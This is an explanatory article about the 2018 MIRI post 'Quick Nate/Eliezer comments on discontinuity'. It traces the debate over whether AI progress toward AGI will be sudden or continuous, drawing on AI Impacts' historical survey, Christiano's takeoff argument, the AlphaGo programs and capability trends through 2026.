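# "Quick Nate/Eliezer comments on discontinuity" (2018): Soares and Yudkowsky on how suddenly AI would improve

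## The case for continuous progress in February 2018

*Quick Nate/Eliezer comments on discontinuity* is a short post that Rob Bensinger published in March 2018 on LessWrong, an online forum that hosted much of the early debate about the risks of advanced AI. It contains remarks by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares on how suddenly AI would improve. All three worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. Yudkowsky had co-founded it, Soares ran it and Bensinger handled its research communications.

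Two articles favoring continuous progress prompted the post. AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, published *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* (2018) on 23 February. Paul Christiano, then a researcher at OpenAI, published *Takeoff speeds* (2018) on his blog a day later. Bensinger warned readers that the MIRI post was not a proper response to either. Yudkowsky's remarks concern only the AI Impacts article, and Soares's come from a separate conversation. A fuller reply was slow to arrive. In a comment in the April 2019 LessWrong thread *Any rebuttals of Christiano and AI Impacts on takeoff speeds*, Bensinger explained that the silence did not mean that MIRI's researchers had come to agree with Christiano.

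The dispute is about takeoff, the period in which AI goes from about human ability to far beyond it. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly the full range of intellectual work people can do, comes near the start of that period. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had classified takeoffs by how long they last in the book *Superintelligence*. AI Impacts notes that a slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. Neither of the February pieces relied on this scale. AI Impacts asked whether AI would depart from trend lines, while Christiano asked what would happen to the world economy first. A person could consistently expect AI to break some trend and the economy to speed up in stages.

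### AI Impacts and the base rate

AI Impacts defines a discontinuity as a single advance that puts some measure of progress well above its past trend, and gives its size in years of progress at the past rate. *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), the running record of the project's historical research, includes an example. Suppose a measure stood at 600 five years ago and had been rising by two units a year, and a new development takes it to 800. The gain of 200 units equals a hundred years of progress at the old rate. Because it took five years, the discontinuity is 95 years. By the same method, the 2018 article found a jump of a little over five years in computer chess in 2007.

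The method requires judgment about how the old trend would have continued. It also excludes first steps from zero, such as the first sale of a new brand of scooter, because they would count as infinitely many years of progress but are uninformative.

Some of the most alarming scenarios seem to require a large jump in AI capabilities. One is a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead so great that whoever holds it can impose their will on everyone else. How much people should prepare for that outcome depends partly on how likely such a jump is.

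AI Impacts began by treating AGI like any other technology. Jumps worth more than about ten years of past progress seemed rare on measures that people care about. The team had verified around five and knew of several other likely cases, but had not finished looking. It therefore started with a low estimate of the chance of such a jump for AGI, then considered whether each argument that AGI is special was a reason to depart from that estimate. None persuaded the team, though it called the question open and its own conclusion less than decisive.

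The most enduring argument for discontinuity starts from human evolution. Humans have succeeded in ways that no other hominid has, yet they diverged from their relatives only recently in evolutionary terms. If a small change in brains once brought an enormous change in results, AI researchers might stumble on a similar change. AI Impacts answered that evolution was optimizing for short-term physical and social success, not for the things humans excel at. It is quite unclear that humans outdo earlier hominids at short-term success by more than those hominids outdid less optimized animals. A designer who aimed directly at humanlike success could probably build agents with chimpanzee-sized brains that were humanlike but somewhat worse. The team also doubted that individual intelligence explains the human lead, which might instead come from language and other ways of pooling knowledge.

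This reply removes a reason to expect a jump. It does not by itself show that the path to AGI is smooth, because it leaves open how much a small design change can do when someone is aiming at general ability. Yudkowsky addressed this step directly in March and did not find it an intuitive rejoinder.

AI Impacts gave the name "one algorithm" to the idea that intelligence is fundamentally simple. Inventors tend to find simple things in a few steps, perhaps one, and if the thing is also valuable, each step should bring huge progress. Some people suspected that the mental moves needed to play the board game Go would, with some additions, suffice for a large class of intellectual work. Others suspected that deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks, already was the algorithm and lacked only hardware and adjustment. If the key insight is still missing, its discovery might cause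 a jump, but if researchers already have it, what remains is mostly to accumulate computing power, which would ordinarily bring continuous progress.

The team replied that people have invented many simple things and jumps are still rare, so simplicity cannot raise the odds of a jump by much. This argument depends on the base rate of jumps being accurate. To overturn it, the team said, someone would need both a strong reason to think intelligence is an unusually simple innovation and evidence that very simple innovations tend to cause jumps.

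AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that taught itself chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself, was a more recent possible discontinuity. If it had caused a jump in the ability of one system to play several games, similar technology might cause others. AI Impacts had not investigated this, and questioned whether anyone had previously tried hard to improve on that measure. A single jump among the many areas of AI research would also be little evidence of where the next would come. But the team said it would expect more discontinuities around AGI if recent AI progress turned out to include a substantial one on a measure that people had already been working to improve. It would raise its expectation by more than the change in base rate alone warranted, because the popular expectation of sudden progress would then look well founded, even without a good explicit argument for it.

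### What the historical study found

The project finished its historical survey in April 2020, after examining 38 trends in about 21 areas, from ship size to superconductors. Grace reported in *Discontinuous progress in history* (2020) that ten events, including the atomic bomb, had clearly moved a trend more than a century ahead of its past rate of progress. Chemical explosives had taken about a thousand years to go from half as effective as TNT to twice as effective, and the first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as effective. Another five events caused clear jumps of between ten and a hundred years. A further 48 put a trend at least ten years ahead of the team's best guess, but the data were too noisy or sparse to confirm these. The survey therefore found fifteen clear cases, compared with around five in the 2018 article. Grace concluded that discontinuities were more common than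 she had thought, "though still not that common".

Of the 38 trends, 20 had at least one jump of more than ten years, and 12 had a clear jump of more than a century. AI Impacts cautions that these shares are upper bounds, because the team picked trends that looked likely to jump. Large, clear jumps were rare, at about one per thousand years of each trend, but on average they accounted for 14% of all the progress in a trend.

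Only two of the trends concerned AI, and neither jumped by ten years' worth of progress at once. The ratings of the best chess programs rose without such a jump from 1984 to 2018. AlexNet, the neural network known for its advance in image recognition in 2012, was only a few years ahead of earlier results in its contest. The image recognition trend had only two years of earlier data, so the two trends are weak evidence about how AI progresses in general.

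Sixteen trends in the survey tracked features of products, such as the size of ships, that are good to have but far from the product's whole purpose. These trends averaged 4.6 jumps each. Six trends came closer to measuring what a product was for, and AI Impacts found only two jumps in total among them, neither large. This fits the reply about evolution, in which progress is smoother on the measure that someone is trying to improve, though six trends is a small sample.

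Sharp changes in the rate of progress also tended to coincide with discontinuities. In a quick check, Grace found such changes in 15 trends, and in 14 of them at least one change coincided with a discontinuity. The record temperature for superconductors rose by 0.41 kelvin a year before a new material in 1987 and by 5.7 kelvin a year afterwards.

The first nonstop flight across the Atlantic, in 1919, shows how smooth progress can produce a sudden jump. Aircraft had been gaining speed and range for years, but they could not affect the record for the fastest crossing until one could fly about 1,600 miles without landing. The first to do so averaged around four times the speed of the fastest ocean liner.

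### Christiano's argument

Christiano argued that progress would be continuous because a nearly finished technology is already valuable. A slightly worse version of something is easier to build than the thing itself, so before anyone has an incredibly intelligent AI, someone will have a slightly worse one. That AI would already transform the world, with economic growth almost as fast and military power almost as great as the better one would bring. The incredibly intelligent AI will therefore arrive in a world that its predecessors have already changed.

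Christiano argued that if a developer could raise some sum to train an AGI able to take over the world, then six months earlier someone would almost certainly have found it worthwhile to raise half as much for one that could merely transform the world, and to collect the profits in between. He thought this pattern had a great historical track record, with nuclear weapons as the biggest exception.

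Christiano thought the best argument for fast takeoff was the comparison between humans and chimpanzees. Chimpanzees have brains about a third the size of humans' but are nearly useless at technology. If the last AI before AGI resembled a chimpanzee, it would be worth little and takeoff would probably be fast. He answered, much like AI Impacts, that human groups became able to outcompete other apes almost by fluke, as a side effect of benefits to individuals, and that evolution didn't select chimpanzees for being good at science. But AI developers will try to make every generation of their systems useful. Their equivalent of the chimpanzee would therefore be nothing like a chimpanzee, and if it had appeared suddenly in 2018, it would probably have given its owner a decisive strategic advantage.

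The same reasoning answered several other objections. Recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves AI and each gain helps produce the next, would begin with cruder systems that improved themselves more slowly. Powerful AI might spread through the economy very quickly and existing AI slowly, but systems in between would spread at intermediate speeds.

Christiano's argument is weakest where it infers that systems with similar designs will have similar value. An aircraft with nine-tenths of the range needed to cross an ocean cannot cross it. The inference is safest if usefulness is spread over many tasks with different thresholds, so that a system that falls short at one can earn money at another. If most of the value depends on crossing a single threshold, such as the ability to do AI research without human help, a long run of steady improvement could precede a very abrupt change in the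 world.

Christiano used "slow takeoff" to mean that AI would have larger effects before superintelligence arrived than it would in a fast takeoff. The name is confusing, and some readers took it to mean that human-level machines would be around for decades while society adjusted. In his fast scenario, growth jumps from 3% a year to 3,000% without passing through 30%, and the world beforehand looks fairly ordinary. In the slow scenario, growth passes through the intermediate rates, and people live through a period of upheaval before AI reaches its full power. Christiano expected that period to last years rather than months or decades. It would give researchers some time to test safety methods and governments some time to react, but he thought people could easily waste that time.

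### The output test

Christiano made the claim measurable using world output, the total value of goods and services the world produces in a year. Takeoff is slow if output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. He also expected an eight-year doubling before a two-year doubling.

Output that doubles in four years grows about 19% a year, since (1 + g)^4 = 2 gives g ≈ 0.19. At 3% a year, doubling takes about 23 years. The slow scenario therefore requires four years of growth at roughly six times the 3% rate before a year of 100% growth.

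The four-year interval has to end before the one-year doubling begins. If an economy grows by 3% a year for three years and then by 100% in the fourth, its output more than doubles over the four years, but only because of the last year, so this counts as a fast takeoff. An economy that grows by 10%, 15%, 25% and 30% also doubles in four years. If it doubles again in the fifth, the takeoff counts as slow, even though output has quadrupled in five years.

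Christiano would be right if world output doubled over four years before it first doubled over one year. It would count as a fast takeoff if the one-year doubling came without an earlier four-year doubling, or if humans lost control of events before either doubling. Ordinary growth alone wouldn't be evidence for either side, however long it lasted, because both expect it to continue until AI is powerful enough to end it.

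Christiano had meant to set a threshold that growth had never crossed. AI Impacts later checked estimates of ancient output for the equivalent pattern, in which output doubles over some interval without having first doubled over an interval four times as long. It found two precedents around the time agriculture began, between 10,000 BC and 4,000 BC. Those estimates are based largely on guesses about population and the assumption that output per person hardly changed. Christiano conceded the error but suspected that better data would make the two accelerations look more gradual.

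Christiano was also less sure of slow takeoff than the argument might suggest. He later put the chance of a fast takeoff, by the output test, at about 30%, and the chance of the more extreme kind of world that Yudkowsky imagined at perhaps 10% to 20%. The remaining 70% covers other outcomes as well as slow takeoff. He gave several of these odds similar to that 10% to 20%, including that explosive growth never comes and that a single dominant power halts growth before the first four-year doubling.

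## What Yudkowsky and Soares answered

*Quick Nate/Eliezer comments on discontinuity* begins with Yudkowsky's first reactions to the AI Impacts article. Bensinger copied these reactions from Twitter so that people could link to them. Yudkowsky was grateful for the article and thought it greatly raised the level of debate. He also thought many steps in its argument needed more detail, and gave two examples.

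On evolution, AI Impacts had replied that natural selection was not aiming at the things humans excel at, such as science and engineering. Yudkowsky did not find it intuitive that this answered the original observation that hominids got better at those things very quickly. He could imagine one detailed argument behind the reply but did not know if it was the one AI Impacts had in mind. A full answer would need some account of how much ability a given amount of effort produces, both for evolution and for engineers.

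The other example was technology trends. Yudkowsky found it hard to tell which arguments used average rates of progress as evidence about "an underlying step of inputs and returns", and which put AI in a reference class to "demand big proof burdens". Suppose doubling the research effort on a technology usually makes it 10% better. If building AGI includes a step that turns effort into improvement in the same way, the 10% figure helps forecast progress on AGI. The forecast can also change for a clear reason, for instance if AI starts doing the research and effort grows much faster than before.

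AI Impacts based its low starting estimate mainly on a reference class. It counted AGI as one more technology, so anyone who expected a jump had to supply strong evidence. The result depends heavily on the choice of class. If the class is new kinds of intelligence on Earth, the most prominent member is human intelligence. The project later found that measures close to a product's purpose jump less often than incidental features do. That finding is closer to an argument about inputs and returns, because it suggests a cause that people can look for in AI.

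### The dispute over human evolution

Yudkowsky gave a fuller answer on evolution in September 2021, in a written commentary on Christiano's essay. Natural selection works by adding genes, and it did not add very many between a chimpanzee-like ancestor and humans. Yet humans became able to do a great many new things at once. Brains that evolved for chipping handaxes and outwitting other people were good enough to build nuclear plants. Yudkowsky concluded that it must be possible for a small addition to something like a chimpanzee's brain to make it far more general, and that this is true whatever evolution was selecting for.

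He agreed with Christiano that because developers aim for generality, their progress should differ at least somewhat from evolution's. But he saw no reason why this difference should make progress smooth. He thought Christiano had found one way the human example might not apply, then returned to assuming gradual progress without describing the path AI would take instead.

Christiano replied a week later that the main difference between chimpanzees and humans was probably size, meaning more neurons and more of the same changes already under way in primates. Chimpanzees are very clever compared with most animals, so they probably already had most of whatever makes humans special. Brains had also been growing faster and faster in both primates and birds long before humans appeared. On this view, evolution produced the important innovations early, in animals of modest intelligence, and then scaled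 them up over a long time.

Yudkowsky countered that if brain size were enough, larger animals should have become intelligent first. Elephants have brains three to four times as heavy as human ones, and a big dinosaur would have needed relatively little extra energy for a bigger brain. That these animals did not become intelligent suggested that hominids had better algorithms, which made extra neurons more useful. Christiano answered that elephants use their large brains to operate large bodies, and that birds are clever with very small ones. He did not deny that algorithms mattered, but he did deny that a crucial one had arrived between chimpanzees and humans. Yudkowsky himself was less sure of that step than he was that hominids had better algorithms than dinosaurs.

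The human example shows that a mind can become much more general over a short stretch of evolution, but not whether this came from a new design or a larger version of an old one. Soares considered that question the central disagreement about AI.

### New systems on steeper curves

In Soares's experience, people usually applied the label "discontinuity" to misreadings of his position. He expected different people to build AI in different ways. Each system would have an improvement curve, showing how its ability rises as people build it and as it learns. Some of these curves would be very steep early on, when the system is just starting to work.

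Soares compared this with Google's search engine, whose quality rose very steeply between not working and working at least a little. A search engine needs several parts, and the others may be almost useless if one is missing, so adding the last part can bring a large gain. An AI system that needs several parts could improve in the same way. He thought that a new system would sometimes "blow past the entire edifice of human knowledge in an afternoon", soon after its builders got it running.

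Soares thought the most important question was whether improvement in early AGI systems designed by humans would come mainly from existing systems moving up their improvement curves or from new systems starting on much steeper ones. He expected the latter. He also still expected that systems that rewrite themselves would gain intelligence "in leaps and bounds", but he did not think this was the main point in dispute.

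A made-up example shows how a steep curve can look like a jump. An old system scores 50 on a test and gains 5 points a year. After four years, a new system starts from zero and gains 200 points a year. The new system catches up when 50 + 5t = 200(t − 4), where t is the number of years since the old system scored 50, so t ≈ 4.4.

| Time | Old system | New system | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year 3 | 65 | none | 65 |
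| Year 4 | 70 | 0 | 70 |
| Year 4, month 4 | 71.7 | 66.7 | 71.7 |
| Year 4, month 5 | 72.1 | 83.3 | 83.3 |
| Year 5 | 75 | 200 | 200 |

Someone who checks once a year sees the best score go from 65 to 70 to 200. The old trend of 5 points a year predicted 75 for year 5, so the score is 125 points, or 25 years, ahead of trend. Neither system's curve jumps at any point, so someone who checks every month sees a steep slope instead. The new system gains about 17 points a month, which is a little over three years of old progress, and no single month brings ten years' worth.

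Secrecy can also make progress look more sudden to outsiders. If a company kept the new system private until year 5, everyone else would see a 25-year jump, even though its own engineers had watched the score climb week by week. At the speed Soares had in mind, even daily checks would make little difference, because a system that gains 200 points in an afternoon gives people almost no time to respond, whether or not its curve is smooth.

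### The record in Go

Soares illustrated the point with AlphaZero. He said nobody was claiming that its learning curve had massive discontinuities, but it was also not just AlphaGo Lee, the program that beat the champion Lee Sedol in March 2016, "with marginally more training". DeepMind had taken the design apart and rebuilt it, and the new system improved along a much steeper curve. Readers can check this against two papers that DeepMind released in late 2017.

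AlphaGo Lee used one neural network to suggest moves and another to estimate who was winning. It first learned from human games, and it judged positions partly by playing fast simulated games to the end. In October 2017, *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, described its replacement, AlphaGo Zero, which had a single network, used no human games or fast simulated games, and began by playing at random. Before each move it searched through possible continuations, which usually found better moves than the network had suggested. DeepMind then trained the network to match the results of the search and to predict the winner. The improved network made the next search stronger, and the cycle repeated.

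AlphaGo Zero overtook AlphaGo Lee after 36 hours of training, whereas AlphaGo Lee had trained for several months. After 72 hours, it beat AlphaGo Lee 100 games to 0. It played on four TPUs, Google's chips for neural networks, while AlphaGo Lee used 48. Silver and colleagues reported that learning progressed smoothly throughout. This fits Soares's description well, because there was no jump during training but the difference between the two systems was very large.

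They also ran two comparisons that help explain the difference. In one, they trained a network of the same design on human games. It was better at first, but the self-taught player was beating it within 24 hours, much as the new system overtakes the old one in the made-up example. In the other, they trained four networks of different designs on the same set of games. Switching to a residual network, a newer type, added over 600 points on the Elo scale, on which a 200-point lead means about a 75% chance of winning. Merging the two networks into one added around 600 more. Because the training games were the same each time, this is the clearest evidence that the redesign itself mattered. In *AlphaGo Zero*, DeepMind's public announcement, Silver and Hassabis (2017) also attributed most of the program's power to the change of algorithm.

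DeepMind rated the successive versions against one another:

| Program | Best-known result | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan | Beat the European champion, October 2015 | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Lee | Beat Lee Sedol 4–1, March 2016 | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Master | Beat top professionals 60–0 online, January 2017 | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Zero, after 40 days | Beat AlphaGo Master 89–11 | 5,185 |

The rebuilt design brought a large gain, but DeepMind reached it in stages. AlphaGo Master had the same network design, learning algorithm and search method as AlphaGo Zero, but started from human games and kept some handcrafted features. It was rated 1,119 points above AlphaGo Lee, compared with 1,446 for AlphaGo Zero. Even AlphaGo Lee had gone through several rounds of learning from its own games, which DeepMind called an initial step toward AlphaGo Zero's method.

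AlphaZero, the program Soares named, was a smaller step in Go. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes a more general version of the method, which used nearly the same settings for three games. AlphaZero passed AlphaGo Lee after 8 hours of training, and after 34 hours it beat the version of AlphaGo Zero trained for three days by 60 games to 40. DeepMind trained AlphaZero for much less time than the strongest version of AlphaGo Zero.

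Those hours of training also used a lot of hardware. Silver and colleagues used 5,000 TPUs to generate AlphaZero's practice games, and 34 hours on 5,000 chips is about 19 years of work for one chip. Go is also unusually easy to practice. AlphaZero knew the rules perfectly, played 21 million games against itself during training, and could tell who had won each one. Most human knowledge can't be gained this way, because people have to run experiments or wait to see what happens. The Go programs support Soares's claim that a redesigned system can improve far faster, but they are weak evidence that one could surpass all human knowledge in an afternoon.

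Christiano objected in the 2021 discussions that Go had drawn very little investment before DeepMind worked on it. Individual programmers or small groups had written the leading Go programs, and large gains are common when a big laboratory takes up a neglected problem. He expected that AI research would have received trillions of dollars by the time anyone was close to AGI, and that many competitors would already have found the easy improvements.

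He still accepted that the jump in Go was large. He estimated that Go programs had been gaining about 200 Elo points a year, and DeepMind's best was about 3,200 points above the leading program of 2012. That is 16 years of progress in five, or 11 years ahead of the trend. Christiano first put the lead at around five years, but after allowing for extra hardware and inflated ratings he settled on about ten, which he agreed was "a lot bigger than 5". AI Impacts counted jumps of roughly ten years or more as substantial. In 2014 Bostrom had extrapolated from the trend that a program might beat the world champion in about a decade, but AlphaGo Lee did so in two years.

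Yudkowsky replied that important advances often happen where little is being invested, even in a well-funded field. Companies were spending billions on better software in 2015, but no other team of about 15 people with that much computing power was trying to build something like AlphaGo. AGI might likewise come from an odd prototype outside the main effort. Christiano's objection is strong if AGI comes from the designs that everyone is already paying to improve, but total spending on AI does much less to prevent a surprise if AGI comes from a design that few people take seriously.

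### Grace's reply

Katja Grace answered Soares on Facebook, and Bensinger added the reply to the post. She usually used "discontinuity" to mean one system doing much better than a previous system, not a jump during the training of a single system. She did not see why a jump in training would matter unless it made the new system discontinuously better than its predecessor, and in that case it seemed to her more relevant to talk about the difference between the systems.

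This clears up much of the confusion over the word "discontinuity". AlphaGo Zero and the new system in the made-up example can both be discontinuities in Grace's sense, even though their learning curves are smooth. Soares had rejected the label, but Grace's use of it covered much of what he expected.

They still disagreed about how likely such a jump was. AI Impacts had found no good reason to expect one around AGI, whereas Soares thought that new systems on much steeper curves would drive progress. His question, where the gains would come from, also differs slightly from hers, so evidence about the size of jumps does not settle it. A long series of new designs, each a little better than the last, would make new systems the main source of improvement without any discontinuity. An old design could also jump far ahead of trend if someone suddenly gave it a hundred times as much computing power.

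### What the post predicts

Soares made a claim about the main source of improvement in early AGI, and a more dramatic one about how fast some new systems would learn. He gave no dates or probabilities for either. He said only that the most extreme case would happen "sometimes", so a new system that takes months to learn would not prove him wrong. Nothing in the post concerns economic growth before AGI. Yudkowsky criticized an argument there but made no forecasts, and he gave his views on growth in later discussions.

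In June 2022 Bensinger added that Soares and Yudkowsky expected people would always be able to find some curves afterwards on which progress toward AGI looked continuous. They did not expect those curves to be the ones with the most practical impact, or think that anyone could pick them out in advance. The writer he was answering replied that believers in continuity likewise expect some curves to jump, mostly on measures that nobody cares about. This makes both positions harder to test, because either side can dismiss an unfavorable graph as measuring the wrong thing unless they agree beforehand on which measures matter.

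Soares's claim about the source of improvement is easier to test, because the test does not depend on finding the right graph. The claim would be wrong if early AGI systems got most of their ability from training existing designs further and making them larger. To apply this test, someone would have to decide how much a developer must change a system before it counts as a new one, which Soares did not specify.

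## Have gains come from existing systems or from new kinds of system?

If Soares was right that most gains come from new designs, a graph of AI ability should bend upward when a new design arrives. If most gains come instead from developers making existing kinds of system larger and training them for longer, the graph should keep roughly the same slope from one release to the next. But many small redesigns can also add up to a straight line, and extra chips can cause a bend, so answering Soares's question also requires evidence about what developers changed.

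### Capability trends

Benchmarks, the standard tests of AI, are hard to use over long periods because models soon get nearly everything right. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) addresses this by estimating each model's ability and each test's difficulty on a single scale. When some models have taken both an easy test and a hard one, their results show how far apart the two tests are in difficulty, which lets researchers compare models that never took the same test. The method does not assume that ability rises steadily with time or computing power, so its estimates can show a break in the trend.

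The research institute Epoch AI publishes a scale of this kind, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150. In September 2026 Epoch AI fitted two straight lines to the scores of models that had set records on release. One line covers reasoning models, which write out a long chain of working before they answer. OpenAI released the first of these, o1-preview and o1-mini, in September 2024. The line for reasoning models rises by 14 points a year, and the line for all other models rises by about 6.

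The table below extends the older line at the same rate beyond February 2025, where Epoch's fit ends.

| Model | Released | ECI score | Older trend | Lead over older trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126 | 123 | 6 months |
| o1-mini | September 2024 | 137 | 133 | 8 months |
| o1 | December 2024 | 143 | 134 | 1.3 years |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | 138 | 1.8 years |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 162 | 143 | 2.9 years |
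| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 174 | 146 | 4.3 years |

Epoch's newsletter of 11 November 2026 reported a record score for Anthropic's Fable 5.2. The gain over the previous record of 169 equaled about four months of progress at the recent rate. The newer trend line predicted about 168 for that week, with a 90% range of 164 to 174, so Fable 5.2 scored at the very top of the range. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly matched it about a week later.

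A single model that beats the trend does not show that the trend has become steeper. Benjamin Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* gave several possible reasons why an earlier Anthropic model beat the trend in 2026. Anthropic had been behind on the index and might have caught up, or it might have made an unusually large increase in training compute that it could not repeat. AI might also have been learning general skills for working as an agent, or speeding up Anthropic's own research, though Todd doubted the latter. Only these last two explanations would be reasons to expect the faster pace to continue.

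No release comes close to the ten-year jumps that AI Impacts looked for, but that is a very demanding standard in a field this fast. At the recent rate, ten years of progress is 140 points. The whole distance from LLaMA-7B, a small model that Meta released in early 2023, to Fable 5.2 is 78 points, so a jump big enough to alarm everyone could still be far smaller than ten years of progress.

The index's points also have no natural meaning, so a straight line on it might be a curve on another reasonable scale. High scores do not guarantee useful work either. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried both models on tasks from Epoch's own work, and neither met the standard Epoch sets for an employee. The trend lines start with GPT-4 in 2023, so they cannot show whether there was a jump in the first five years after Soares's remarks.

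### The break in 2024

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested whether the faster progress was real. It fitted eight kinds of curve to the early part of each record, from a single straight line to a curve that reaches infinity at a fixed date, and checked how well each predicted later results, mainly looking six months ahead. For three of the four measures, the best predictor was two lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models began with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others.

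One of the three measures was the time horizon developed by METR, a group that evaluates AI systems. It is the length of task that a model completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. Epoch used the logarithm of the time horizon, which rises in a straight line when the doubling time is constant. If the slope becomes two to three times as steep, the horizon doubles two to three times as often, so one that had been doubling every year would double every four to six months.

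Growth in the same measure can look steady over a longer period. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, treated the time horizon as growing at a constant exponential rate from 2019 to 2025, alongside computing power. They combined this with a model in which spending on compute also produces better algorithms, and derived that growth in the horizon must be proportional to growth in compute. On that account, the long trend can be explained without a dramatic new design, although a single line fitted to six years can hide a change near the end.

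Epoch's data also do not prove that the slope changed all at once, because on any one measure, several steadily accelerating curves predicted about as well as the two lines. The measures that sped up rely mostly on mathematics and programming, where a computer can check answers and developers can easily train models by trial and error. The fourth measure, based on unusual machine learning problems called WeirdML, showed no acceleration. Models get only five attempts at each WeirdML problem and no outside tools, and its record includes only a year of results from before reasoning models.

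Even so, the arrival of reasoning models is the best candidate in these data for the kind of event Soares described. Systems built in this new way were ahead of the old trend almost from the start, and then improved faster. But it is hard to decide how new the approach was, because reasoning models are still language models. Around the same time, developers began giving them far more computing power to answer each question, used much more reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts, and trained them to write out their reasoning. Epoch could not separate the effects of these changes.

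80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice and covers AI, reported in early 2026 that more than two-thirds of the improvement came from extra time to think. It relied on figures that the philosopher Toby Ord had pieced together from company disclosures. If that is right, most of the first gain came from using more compute on each answer. That gain also looked hard to repeat, because the world did not have enough chips to increase thinking time tenfold again for ordinary use. Reinforcement learning also required a lot of compute. A model might reason for hundreds of pages and learn only whether its final answer was right, and Ord estimated that it could learn as little as a millionth as much per unit of compute this way as it did from learning to predict text.

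Many analysts therefore expected progress to slow in 2026, but it did not. The best ECI score rose from 155 in December 2025 to 174 eleven months later. 80,000 Hours had allowed for this, because AI companies had repeatedly scaled up one method until its returns shrank and then found another. They first scaled up learning to predict text, then training on human feedback, then reasoning. A fairly steady overall trend can thus contain several shorter curves that start steeply and then flatten. This supports Soares's view of where improvement comes from, if a new training method counts as a new system. It gives much less support to the idea that a new system will leave all the others behind.

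### Sources of the gains

Researchers usually measure algorithmic progress by how quickly the compute needed to train a model of a given ability falls. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* counts gains from better data as well as better algorithms, and calls the term "algorithmic progress" a bit of a misnomer. This matters for Soares's question because training the same network on better text hardly makes it a new kind of system.

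Estimates of the rate vary widely. The standard estimate is that the required compute fell to a third each year from 2012 to 2023. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimated a fall of about sixfold a year, and MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimated between 16-fold and 60-fold a year for 2023 to 2025. The MIRI estimate concerns how little compute a developer needs to match something an earlier model has already done. It does not directly measure how fast the best models improve, and followers may have an advantage over leaders because they can train on a stronger model's outputs. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* attributes most of the fall in the cost of running models to this practice, known as distillation, and argues that two common estimates of training efficiency are misleading.

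Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that algorithmic progress had dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier, and outsiders had typically overestimated the amount. This makes it hard to attribute recent gains to ever-larger training runs. But Kaplan also called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, since researchers need it to find better methods.

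Better methods could still mean either a few new designs or many small adjustments. The clearest case of a new design is the transformer, the type of neural network behind modern language models, introduced in 2017. EA Crux Project's *Algorithms (AI Capabilities)* summarizes research that attributes 91% of efficiency gains at the largest scales to the transformer and the Chinchilla scaling laws, a set of rules for balancing a model's size against its training data. Both bring little benefit at small scales. The 91% figure is secondhand, depends on extrapolating to the largest scales, and combines the transformer's gains with those from the scaling laws.

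A design whose advantage grows with scale has a steeper curve in Soares's sense. Suppose an old network gains 5 points each time its training compute rises tenfold, a new one gains 7, and the two are equal at some small scale. After n tenfold increases, the new network has gained 7n points. The old one needs 1.4n tenfold increases to match it, which takes 10^(0.4n) times as much compute as the new one used. That is about 2.5 times as much when n = 1 and 100 times as much when n = 5. Someone who compared the two using little compute would see only a modest improvement and could easily miss the more important design.

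However, this curve is steep in compute, and developers took years to climb it. The transformer was also about nine months old when Bensinger posted Soares's remarks. If AGI comes from transformers, much of the improvement since then has come from a design that already existed, through larger models, better data and new training methods. Counting from 2015 instead of 2018 would change the answer from existing systems to new ones, which would favor Soares. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) adds that scaling laws, which relate a model's performance to its training compute, do not directly measure what any particular innovation contributed, so the credit is hard to divide.

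GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, was an early test of the same question. It had much the same design as GPT-2 but about a hundred times as many parameters, the numbers a network adjusts in training. On Penn Treebank, a standard test of predicting English text, it was close to the trend, or perhaps a couple of years ahead. Its new abilities, such as doing some arithmetic and picking up a task from a few examples, were harder to foresee, and people who defended the trend as predictable could not point to anyone who had forecast them in 2018. The writer Gwern Branwen was among those who thought the smooth trend left out what mattered. GPT-3 is evidence that an existing design can produce surprising abilities just by growing, so whether improvement comes from existing or new designs is a poor guide to how sudden it will feel.

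### The next paradigm

The trends since 2018 mostly describe language models, but some researchers expect AGI to come from something else. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies brain-like AI, made the strongest recent case for a sudden takeoff from a new kind of system in *Foom and doom 1* (2025). Byrnes argues that once a new paradigm does anything impressive that language models cannot, reaching superintelligence will take very little further research, perhaps 0 to 30 person-years. *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of AI progress, assumes the same step will take millions of person-years.

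Byrnes thinks that intelligence has a fairly simple core, which the human brain shows is possible. Language models reach a useful level early because they imitate human writing. A system that had to work out its own understanding, as AlphaZero did in Go, would be useless for most of its development and would need only a little more work once it became useful. Researchers who understood the brain's method in outline could draw on about 100,000 neuroscience papers for the details. Byrnes says that anyone who expects a slower transition should be able to name the missing ingredient that would hold such a system back.

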